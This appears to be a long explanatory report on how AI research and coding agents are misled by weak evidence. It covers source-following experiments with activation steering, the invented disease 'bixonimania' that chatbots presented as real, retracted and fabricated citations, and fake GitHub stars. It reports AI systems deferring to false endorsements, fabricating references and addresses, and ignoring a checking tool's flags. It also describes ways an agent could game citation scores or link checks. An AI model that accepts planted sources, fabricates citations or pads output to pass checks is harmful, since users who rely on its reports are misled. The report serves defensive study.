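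Four of the eight models gave much less weight to a user who claimed to be an expert than to a verified source. The verified source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. The gap was smaller or unclear in Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models, and Gemini followed neither. Developers have worked to stop models from simply agreeing with users, but these results suggest that a model that resists users may still follow a bad source.

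The prompts may explain the contrast with AuthorityBench, where citations made several models less likely to accept a claim. A model can doubt a named author and journal, but it can take an unnamed "verified source" as information from whoever set the task. The trivia questions also offered only two answers, which gives a weak signal more influence.

### Removing the effect from inside the model

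A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the model to the next. Kumar and Chopra looked for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies an endorsement by a source, then removed it:

1. They gave the model each question in three forms: with no note (N), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (C), and with a verified source endorsing the wrong answer (W).
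2. They recorded the activations at one layer and one point in the text, then averaged them across questions to get μ_N, μ_C and μ_W.
3. They added the average changes that the two kinds of endorsement caused, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{(\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N)}{\lVert(\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N)\rVert}$$

4. They subtracted any part of *v* that overlapped with the model's usual assistant persona, so that the intervention couldn't work just by changing that persona, and rescaled what was left.
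5. As the model processed a prompt with a wrong endorsement, they removed the part of its activations *h* that pointed along *v*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

6. They let the model finish its answer and checked whether it still followed the source.

Suppose *v* and *h* each had two numbers instead of thousands, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1). Then *h* · *v* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the method subtracts 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activations have no component along *v*, and the component at right angles to *v* is unchanged.

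The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer that the source endorsed, before and after removal. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the researchers reused the direction they had found with trivia.

| Model | Trivia | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
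| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Removing the direction helped in four of the five models but nearly eliminated the problem only in Qwen3.5. In the same four models, adding the direction to prompts that mentioned no source made between 16% and 59% of correct answers wrong. This suggests the direction helps cause the problem. In Gemma-4, the direction seems to represent the presence of an endorsement without controlling whether the model follows it.

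Some of the improvement may come from how the answers were scored. After removal, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a tag with the correct year, 1961, and the scoring software counted the answer as correct. Kumar and Chopra also chose the layer and strength that worked best, which tends to make results look better than they are. They found no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests, but the tests were small enough that they could have missed losses of 6 to 14 points.

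In a related experiment closer to a research agent's work, the researchers put the false endorsement inside a retrieved document. Removing a direction they had fitted only to wrong endorsements reduced wrong answers by 23 to 31 percentage points in the four models they tested, from starting rates of 41% to 70%.

None of these experiments tested whether the models could still learn from a correct source, so an agent that ignored every source would pass them despite being useless for research. Removing the direction may weaken a model's response to correct endorsements as well as wrong ones, because step 3 combines the two.

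## An invented disease and retracted papers that AI systems accepted

The false endorsements in these experiments appeared only in the researchers' prompts. In spring 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania and put it on the open web to see whether chatbots would repeat the false claim. It supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how a language model comes to treat a disease loosely mentioned online as an established one.

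### How the disease spread

The team started with posts on the blogging site Medium in mid-March 2024. It then submitted two papers to preprints.org, a server that posts papers before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, appeared on 26 April. It describes software that detects the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), which describes a randomized trial of blue light, followed on 6 May.

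Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's 2026 report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*, Perplexity said it affects one person in 90,000.

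The reported dates suggest that Copilot and Gemini had only the blog posts to go on, although many accounts present this as chatbots falling for fake papers. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and NDTV gives the same date for Gemini's. Neither preprint went online until almost two weeks later. If those dates are right, no clue in the preprints could have warned the two chatbots. Perplexity's answer may have come from a preprint, since its figure appears in the abstract of the photograph study.

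The answers also depended on how people asked. Some people named the disease, which invites a chatbot to explain it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The case shows that chatbots can accept an invented disease, but nobody has published a count of how often they accepted or rejected this one.

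In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. It describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cites the fake trial. An agent that found both the trial and the article might count two sources for the disease, although the article adds no evidence of its own. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, warns of a similar loop that runs entirely through AI systems, in which one system cites another's claim and the claim later returns as apparent confirmation.

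*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann quotes the retraction notice in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. It refers to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease." These problems with the references don't show that the measurements of the 250 patients were wrong. On 10 April 2026, preprints.org withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as fabricated, after it had been online for 23 months. The site has also taken down the photograph study.

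### What a reader or a lookup would have caught

Osmanovic Thunström's team filled the preprints with signs that they were fake. The table sorts the main ones by what an agent would have had to do to find them.

| What the agent does | Clue |
|---|---|
| Reads the title and abstract | "Mania" is a psychiatric term, not one for eye conditions |
| | The trial's title announces an "r-BS design" |
| | Both abstracts put blue light at 500–700 nm, which is green to red |
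| | The trial's abstract mentions Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but that scale runs from I to VI |
| Looks up the metadata | The authors' university and its city don't exist |
| | The lead author's name roughly means "lying loser" |
| | The photograph study, submitted in April 2024, cites that year's eighth issue of a monthly journal |
| Reads the full text | The photograph study's results section contains the words "this entire paper is made up" |
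| | The trial recruited "made-up individuals" |
| | The authors thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise |
| | The money came from the Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" |

The plainest admissions are all in the full text. The two abstracts contain only clues, which take some knowledge of optics or dermatology to recognize. An agent that cites from search snippets, as many do, would have seen a short and fairly ordinary medical summary.

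Someone who wanted to deceive readers would leave out the jokes, so an agent that notices the reference to Starfleet Academy may still miss a serious forgery. Checking the numbers would have helped more. Participants in the fake trial rated the pinkness of their eyelids from 1 to 10. The exposed group's average started at 7 and rose by 3, which, taken at face value, means all 50 people ended on the highest rating. The paper also reports p = 0.52 for the difference in age between the two groups, but the means and standard deviations printed beside it give about 0.62. A more careful forger could avoid both mistakes.

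The strongest warning sign in April 2024 was probably that nobody else had written about the disease. Every mention led back to the same few recent pages. An agent can check for this by searching for a description that doesn't depend on the source it already has. A new discovery would also fail this check, so an agent that finds no independent description should tell the user that the claim rests on one unreviewed source.

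### What the companies replied

Google told *Nature* that Gemini's answers reflected an earlier model. OpenAI replied that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information", but Tangermann reports that ChatGPT's answers were still inconsistent in 2026. One answer to *Nature* described bixonimania as probably made up, but an answer a few days later described it as real.

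Neither reply explains how the disease reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose collection of web pages is widely used as training data. That may explain some later answers, but it is less likely to explain Copilot's on 13 April. The blog posts had appeared only about four weeks earlier, which is very little time to collect pages, train a model on them and release it. Copilot can search the web, so it could have found the posts that way. Asking the same models with search turned off would have helped show whether the answers came from training or search, but none of the published accounts describes such a test.

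The remedy depends on how a false claim reached the agent. An agent that finds the claim by searching can inspect the page, including its date and author, but there may be no page to check if the claim came from training. Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the *Cureus* citation made chatbots more confident, which is plausible, though she gives no comparison of their answers before and after it. Repeating the experiment now would prove little, because many articles online explain that bixonimania is fake.

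### What preprint status is worth

The server posted the photograph study 11 days after submission and the trial two days after submission. Both pages labeled the paper as not peer-reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints academia's "tabloids" because anything can end up on a preprint server, and she was surprised that chatbots treated them as serious sources.

How much the preprint label should count depends on the field. Suppose that in medicine, 10% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones are still available only as preprints two years after they first appear. Finding only a preprint at that point has a likelihood ratio of one-third, which lowers the probability that the paper is sound from 49% to 24%. In machine learning, where researchers routinely post preprints and many never submit to a journal, the shares might be 40% and 50%, and the probability would fall only to 43%. These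 shares are invented, but they show why one fixed penalty for preprints would be a mistake. An agent should also penalize a week-old preprint less than one that has gone unpublished for years.

An agent that excluded preprints and accepted only peer-reviewed papers could still have found bixonimania in *Cureus* after November 2024.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

A fake preprint may go years without an official warning, and even when a paper has one because it was retracted, language models often fail to mention it.

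In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* quotes Thelwall as saying that ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers as high quality. Because the task was to judge quality, the model may have had information about some retractions and not mentioned it.

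In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the title and abstract of each of 161 retracted papers and asked whether the paper had been retracted. The papers had attracted wide attention online, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The figures would probably have been even lower for less famous papers.

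Asking several models barely helps. All three missed the same 125 papers, or 78% of the total, presumably because they were trained on overlapping text.

Given titles and abstracts from eight journals, the models wrongly called a paper retracted only 28 times in about 48,800 answers. With the models' answers pooled, a "yes" was roughly 260 times as common for retracted papers as for others, a very high likelihood ratio. But retractions are rare. If journals have retracted one in 500 of the papers an agent might cite, a "yes" raises the probability of retraction only to about 35%. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.85, so it barely changes the agent's initial estimate.

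An agent should look up any claim by a model that a paper was retracted, which takes seconds. Thelwall concludes that users can safely ignore false claims of retraction because they don't seem to reflect errors in the paper, but an agent can't know in advance which claims are false. It also shouldn't rely on the model's explanation, because even when the models correctly identified a retraction, the details they gave were usually wrong. For one sound mathematics paper, a model generated a fake retraction notice with a journal, an incomplete identifier and accusations of plagiarism.

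The models also could not tell which papers deserved retraction by reading them. When Thelwall asked them to find "clear errors" in full papers, Gemma 3 reported errors in 97% to 100% of each journal's articles, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%. A spot check of 30 articles found only two plausible problems serious enough to matter, and both were too complex to settle.

Access to the text doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chauhan reports a study by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Newer models with search can check a paper's status but may not do so unless their instructions require it. Retraction labels do seem to work when a model sees them. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models recognized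 them as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

### How to look up a retraction

Most journal articles have a DOI, an identifier that stays the same when the article's web address changes. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs for publishers, stores a record for each article. When a journal retracts a paper, its publisher should register the retraction notice with Crossref and link it to the original DOI. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, keeps a separate database with more than 50,000 entries, including retractions that publishers never registered properly. Crossref also distributes this database.

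An agent can check a paper in five steps:

1. Find the DOI, and confirm that the title, authors and year in the Crossref record match the paper.
2. Look in that record for a linked retraction, withdrawal, correction or expression of concern (a journal's warning that it has doubts about a paper).
3. Search the Retraction Watch database for the same DOI.
4. Open the publisher's current page instead of relying on a saved copy.
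5. If there is a notice, read the reason for it.

The last step matters because journals retract papers for fabricated data, honest mistakes, plagiarism and problems with references, and these reasons imply different things about the findings. A plagiarized result, for example, may well be true. The agent should still warn the user, whatever the reason for the retraction.

A preprint and its journal version usually have different DOIs, so the agent should run the retraction check on both. It should also check any earlier paper that the argument mainly relies on, because a review article can pass the check even when its main conclusion depends on a retracted trial.

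Retraction records have gaps. In *Retractions in Arts and Humanities*, Heibi and Peroni (2023) examined 343 retractions and could not identify or locate many of the notices. Journals didn't always publish the notice separately from the original paper, and some notices explained the reasons fully while others were very brief. An agent that looks for only one standard kind of record will miss some retractions.

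The records can also be late. From November 2024 to March 2026, anyone who looked up the *Cureus* article would have found no retraction. So although a retraction notice is strong evidence against relying on a paper, an assistant that finds none has only weak evidence in the paper's favor, especially if the paper is new or few people have tried to check it.

### Scoring an agent on retractions

Chauhan proposes a score for how well an agent handles retracted work:

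$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations used as support})}$$

Suppose an agent's report uses 20 citations to support its claims, and three are to retracted papers that it doesn't flag. The score is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. If the agent adds a warning to one of the three, the score rises to 0.90. Citing a retracted paper to describe the scandal around it doesn't lower the score, because the agent isn't using the paper to support a claim.

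Retraction Watch and Crossref data show which citations are to retracted papers, but someone still has to decide whether each one supports a claim and whether the warning is adequate. The score also has loopholes. An agent that makes 60 supporting citations instead of 20 scores 0.95 with the same three retracted papers, and an agent that cites nothing scores a perfect 1. Chauhan leaves irrelevant references out of the count to discourage padding, but an agent can still pad with relevant ones. And the score weights all citations equally, so a retracted trial behind the report's main recommendation lowers it no more than one behind a passing remark.

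On ordinary questions, the score would barely distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from large databases would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. At that rate, an agent that never checks for retractions would get a perfect score on about 96% of reports with 20 citations. A useful test therefore needs questions about topics where retracted papers are common, such as disputed treatments. It should also report how many retracted papers appeared in the search results, so an agent doesn't get credit for avoiding papers it never saw.

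### References that don't exist

An agent may also cite something that nobody ever published. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems were fabricated, depending on the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search was at the low end.

The researchers sent a request to each address. If the request failed or returned an error, they searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it didn't. All the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models were counted as fabricated. Stale links suggest that a system found real pages through an outdated index, a problem that needs a different fix from invented addresses.

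The method can't prove that an address never existed. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but the archive misses many real pages, and any of those that later went offline would count as fabricated. The true rates could be somewhat lower or higher.

Giving models a tool that runs these checks cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. The check itself doesn't depend on the model, but it only helps if the model uses the result. The much smaller gpt-5-nano called the tool and then kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

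Paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors left about 10% to 20% of addresses uncertain. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. So an agent that deleted every address it couldn't confirm would lose many good sources, including academic ones, since large publishers often block automated requests.

A reference to a paper needs a closer check than a web address does. A fabricated reference can combine a real title with the wrong authors, or attach a genuine DOI to a paper that doesn't exist, so the agent has to compare every detail with the registered record. Checking the photograph study's reference list this way would have raised suspicion, because some entries give a publisher or a government agency where the journal's name belongs.

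Published papers contain fabricated references too. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, found 100 of them across 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, according to Chauhan. An agent that copies references from papers at a respected conference can therefore pick up fabricated ones. Khurana and colleagues found that fabricated references can also make a model doubt true claims.

Finding that a source exists is much weaker evidence about a claim than finding that it doesn't. Suppose 99% of the references cited for sound claims exist, and 90% of those cited for unsound claims do. Finding that a reference exists then multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by only 1.1, while finding that it doesn't exist divides them by 10. The URL checker has the same limit, because it confirms that a page loads but not that the page supports the claim. A model told to fix its dead links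 could pass the check by replacing one with a live page on roughly the same subject.

Banchhor and colleagues' reference to the bixonimania trial would have passed every check that the source existed. The link worked, and the authors, year and title matched the preprint. Someone had to open the page and read it to find out that the disease was invented.

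## GitHub stars: what they measure and how they are bought

An agent looking for code has no equivalent of a paper's retraction notice to consult. It usually finds a repository on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and one of the first things it sees is the star count. Any GitHub user can star a repository by clicking a button, whether or not they have run the code. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Koch, Klein and Johns, 2024) quotes GitHub's documentation, which describes stars as a way to "keep track of projects you find interesting". People also use them to support a maintainer or recommend a project to their followers.

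Borges and Valente (2018) surveyed 791 developers for *What's in a GitHub Star?*, and three out of four said they considered a project's GitHub star count before using or contributing to it.

### How well stars track use

Koch and colleagues compared stars with downloads for 925,978 PHP, Ruby and JavaScript packages. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 and can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. The correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. About a quarter of PHP packages and a fifth of Ruby packages had many downloads but few stars. Many of these are probably small utilities that other packages install automatically, so developers can depend on them without knowing their names.

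Automated build systems inflate download counts by fetching the same package repeatedly. Koch and colleagues therefore also searched the front pages of popular websites for traces of 58 JavaScript libraries. The number of sites using a library had a correlation of 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads. But stars and downloads had a correlation of 0.52 with each other in this group, compared with 0.14 for JavaScript as a whole, so the 58 libraries may not be typical.

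An agent can also read the wrong count. The charting package highcharts had 165 million downloads but appeared to have only 203 stars, because its registry entry linked to a secondary repository. The main repository had 11,683. A package can just as easily link to a famous project's repository and appear to have that project's stars.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which star counts also failed to predict a project's importance or whether it would last. An agent most needs to know whether highly starred code is more likely to work, but none of these studies tested this, so they provide no likelihood ratio for that question.

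### How StarScout finds fake stars

Sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, for as little as 10 cents per star. Some developers trade stars with each other, and some companies give gifts to people who star their projects. Hao He and colleagues count all these stars as fake. To find fake stars, they built StarScout, a program that searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns.

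One sign StarScout looks for is low activity, meaning that an account has starred a single repository and done almost nothing else on GitHub. A real person might also sign up, star one project and never return, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of them starred the same repository.

The other pattern is lockstep, in which the same group of accounts keeps starring the same repositories at about the same times. A seller with a limited number of accounts who promises quick delivery will find this hard to avoid. StarScout looks for at least *n* accounts and *m* repositories where each repository received stars from at least a share *ρ* of *n* accounts within some window of length Δ*t*.

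In a small example, *n* and *m* are both 3, *ρ* is 0.5 and the window is 30 days. Each repository then needs stars from at least 1.5 accounts, so at least two. The dates below are invented.

| Account | Repository x | Repository y | Repository z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 March | 10 April | – |
| b | 9 March | – | 3 June |
| c | – | 28 April | 20 June |

Repository x received two stars within 7 days, y within 18 days and z within 17 days, so the group is in lockstep. No account starred all three repositories, and each repository has its own window. If account c had waited until 28 May to star y, y's two stars would have been 48 days apart and the group would not have been in lockstep.

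Three accounts could easily match by chance, so the real search required at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout starts from individual repositories and expands each group step by step. This method, which Facebook adopted to catch fake likes, can miss some groups.

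Fake accounts also star famous projects, probably to look normal, and those projects have done nothing wrong. A final filter therefore keeps a repository only if more than 10% of all its stars are fake and it had at least one month with more than 50 fake stars, making up over half of that month's total.

### What the fake stars promoted

StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars across 26,254 repositories. The final filter reduced this to 3.81 million fake stars across 18,617 repositories, given by about 301,000 accounts. Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated in small projects. In July 2024, the peak month, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake star campaign.

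The researchers tested StarScout on a known malware network that had promoted its repositories with fake stars. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. The researchers couldn't measure false alarms directly, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% had, compared with 5% of ordinary repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that the flagged repositories were unusual, but GitHub may have removed many of them for malware or piracy, so the disappearances don't prove that any particular star was fake. The result also depends heavily on the filter, since only 14% of the repositories flagged for low activity without it had disappeared.

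Most of the deleted repositories had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were mostly malware in disguise. One repository they inspected had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake. Its front page described a blockchain application, but the code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

In a random sample of the repositories still online, 31% were spam or malware. Another 20% were tutorials or demonstrations, and 15% were AI projects, many of them startup products or code for academic papers. A research agent looking for a paper's code could therefore find inflated star counts even if it avoids pirated software.

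Buying stars seems to attract little lasting attention. In a statistical model of monthly repository data, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with gains of 0.36% and 0.15% over the same periods. After two months, repositories with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones.

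Even the brief gain may not be entirely real. The model counts a star as real unless StarScout flagged it, so fake stars that StarScout missed could look like later growth in real stars if the seller delivered them over several weeks. Buying stars may not cause the later decline either, since people who buy stars may also neglect their projects.

### An experiment with bought stars

Shen and Sood avoided this problem by choosing at random which projects received stars. They took 622 Python packages that were new to PyPI, the main public registry for Python, in April 2023. They asked their contacts to star 100 of them, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of those 100. The other 522 received nothing. The table shows the results three months later, when the median untreated package had 119 downloads.

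| Treatment | Packages | Extra stars (median) | Difference in median downloads | 95% confidence interval | Difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars from contacts | 75 | 20 | +28 | −28 to 84 | 80 |
| Stars from contacts and a seller | 25 | 69 | +7 | −93 to 107 | 142 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the stars had no detectable effect on contributions to the projects either. But the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The last column shows the smallest effect it could reliably detect, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error. For a typical package, the bought stars would have had to more than double downloads to have an effect that large. The confidence interval includes increases in downloads of up to 90%.

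In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,823 packages 100 times, then compared them with 19,142 others. Over the next 145 days, the gap between the two groups' median downloads didn't grow. The estimate rules out more than about 15 extra downloads for a typical package. The experiment may be a weak test of how people react to popularity, though, because PyPI publishes its download records in a separate database that few developers may check before choosing a package.

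These results are compatible with He and colleagues' findings. If their estimate applied to new Python packages, 69 fake stars would bring roughly one extra real star to a package that normally gains one a month, an effect far too small for an experiment with 25 packages to detect. The two studies also cover different audiences. Someone looking for a free copy of Photoshop may be less careful than a developer whose own program will break if a package is bad.

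A malware seller can profit without influencing the typical developer. At 10 cents a star, 50 stars cost $5, and stealing from one victim's cryptocurrency wallet could bring in many times that. An experiment that measures median downloads would not detect that one victim.

### Which libraries AI models choose

Shen and Sood suggest that developers resist fake popularity because they have good reason to examine a package and some skill at it. They worry that coding agents, which often install packages with little human oversight, may be easier to fool.

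Models tend to recommend popular software. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) asked six models from 2024 to answer 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The models' answers used 47 libraries from outside Python's standard collection. The median library had 6,962 stars, 1,140 dependents (other projects that rely on it) and nearly eight years of history. By comparison, the median package in each of the three languages that Koch and colleagues studied had two or three stars.

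This doesn't show that the stars influenced the models, which were given only the questions, without star counts. Models learn about libraries from the code and discussions in their training data, and widely used libraries appear there often and also collect stars. Some of the questions named a library, and for many of the others a popular one may have been the best answer.

Coding agents don't always choose the most established tool. Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* counted the tools that agents picked for common jobs in web development. In 88 responses about managing an application's data, the agents picked Zustand 57 times and never picked Redux, an older rival that has long been a standard choice. Amplifying links such shifts to more recent training data.

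In real projects, coding agents seldom add a new library. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. They used 3,988 different external libraries, far more variety than earlier studies found when models wrote code outside an existing project. Much of that variety probably reflects what human developers had already installed. All the projects had more than 100 stars, so the study can't show what agents do in new or obscure ones.

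### Remembered popularity and displayed popularity

Stars bought today can't affect which libraries an existing model recommends from its training data alone. They could matter when an agent searches for something unfamiliar, such as a program that finds duplicate patient records, and sees a star count beside each result. But recommendations from training data may be out of date, for example if a library's maintainer abandoned it last month.

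No published experiment seems to have varied the star counts shown to a coding agent, although Shen and Sood call for one. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of choice.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, had five models choose between software tools that did the same job, changing one part of a tool's listing at a time. Small details had large effects. When an email tool called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", models chose it over an otherwise identical tool only 1% to 10% of the time. But when a request had a requirement only one tool could meet, all five models chose that tool. Li, Qiao and Gao didn't test popularity counts, but if star counts work the same way, they will matter most when an agent can't see any useful difference between two repositories.

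Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did vary popularity counts in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, but for songs. They gave 13 models the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some runs, agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Every count started at zero, so any early lead came from the agents' own choices.

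Showing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. When the songs were in random order, the models' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent judgments as people's choices had in a similar experiment with music downloads. When the most recommended songs were at the top of the list, the models' choices moved about four times as far as people's. More capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ranked list. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real songs, while the models only read lyrics.

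The choices of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts. If coding agents behave similarly, a small batch of fake stars could have a lasting effect by steering early agents, whose choices then influence later ones. But Hashemi and colleagues show only that models can follow a displayed count when choosing songs, about which people can reasonably disagree. Their study doesn't show how much models would follow stars when they have better evidence about the code, such as from running it to see whether it works.

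To test directly whether star counts affect agents' choices, researchers could give agents the same repositories under invented names, with star counts assigned at random. They would repeat each choice to measure how often it changes by chance. A second round with the real names would show how much a model's memory of a repository reduces the effect of a misleading count.

### Signals that cost more to fake

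An agent can learn more from stars by checking when they arrived and who gave them. The stars that Shen and Sood bought all came from accounts created around the same day, about three weeks earlier. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) looks for new accounts, empty profiles and bursts of at least 50 stars in an hour, and flags a star only if at least two of these signs are present. A burst can still be genuine if a project suddenly becomes famous. An account's age alone doesn't prove that its stars are genuine, because many of the accounts that StarScout found acting in lockstep had been active for a long time.

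A package's dependents, the other packages that rely on it, are better evidence of use than stars because their developers have built something that uses it. He et al. found 738 registry packages linked to repositories with fake star campaigns, and 70% of them had no dependents. They don't give the same figure for ordinary packages, many of which also have no dependents, so the 70% doesn't show how strongly a lack of dependents suggests fake stars. An agent shouldn't hold a lack of dependents against a new package, or against a standalone application that other software wouldn't build on. It should also check who the dependents are, since an attacker can publish empty packages that depend on a malicious one.

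A long history of maintenance takes more patience to fake than stars do. About 84% of the repositories with fake star campaigns were active for less than ten days, so ignoring very new repositories would exclude most of them, but it would also exclude the code for newly published papers. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a catalog of abuse on GitHub, includes fake contributor identities and automatic updates that make a project look active. Release dates recorded by a package registry are harder to alter than dates in the repository, which its owner can set.

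A project with a genuine history can still be unsafe. In 2024, an attacker added a backdoor to xz, a widely used compression tool, after spending years earning its maintainer's trust.

Repositories with fake star campaigns also had few issues, the public threads in which users report problems and maintainers reply. The number of open issues is hard to interpret, because a high count can mean that a project has many users or that its maintainer has stopped responding. An agent should therefore also read the threads. On the cryptocurrency-stealing repository with 111 stars, someone had opened an issue to warn that the code contained malware.

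## Repository files and package metadata as evidence

An agent can learn little about code from its star count, so it has to open the repository. Suppose the repository contains a program that detects duplicate patient records. The author wrote or chose nearly everything on the front page, and GitHub verifies almost none of it.

| File | Who writes it | Who checks it | What an agent can learn from it |
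|---|---|---|---|
| README (the front page) | The author | Nobody | What the author claims the program does |
| Licence | The author, usually by copying a standard text | Nobody, unless there is a dispute | Whether the user may use the code |
| Dependency list | The author or a tool | The installer, which stops if a version doesn't exist | Which other packages the program needs |
| Tests | The author | Anyone who runs them | Which behavior the author thought to check |
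| CITATION.cff | The author | Nobody | Which work the author wants users to cite |
| Changelog | The author | Nobody, though a package registry keeps its own release dates | What the author reports changing |
| Badges | An outside service or the author | The service, for some badges | Anything from test results to a link to a chat room |
| AGENTS.md | The author, often with an AI tool | Nobody | How the author wants coding agents to work on the project |

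Most of these files contain the author's unverified claims. A few point to records that a third party computes or signs, such as a test result from an outside service. An agent can give those records more weight, because the author can't change them by editing a file.

A licence needs less checking than most repository files, because the author's statement itself grants the permission. The only risk is that the author copied someone else's code. A CITATION.cff file, which lists a project's title, authors and often a related paper, needs more checking. Anyone can name a famous paper in one, so the agent should open the paper and look for a link back to the repository.

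A dependency list is most useful when it pins versions, naming one exact release of each package. Without pins, someone who installs the program next year may get different code from what its author used. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found dependency lists in only 30 of 52 repositories for open-source language models. An old pinned list makes a program easier to reproduce but may make it less safe to run, because pins can preserve old flaws. In the same study, 75.8% of the projects with dependency configurations included at least one package version with a known vulnerability.

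### Which badges tracked real qualities

A badge is a small image in the README, such as a green label reading "build passing". In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, Trockman, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied badges in 294,941 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. They first surveyed 32 maintainers and 57 contributors, and found that 88% of the maintainers but only 53% of the contributors considered badges a sign of quality.

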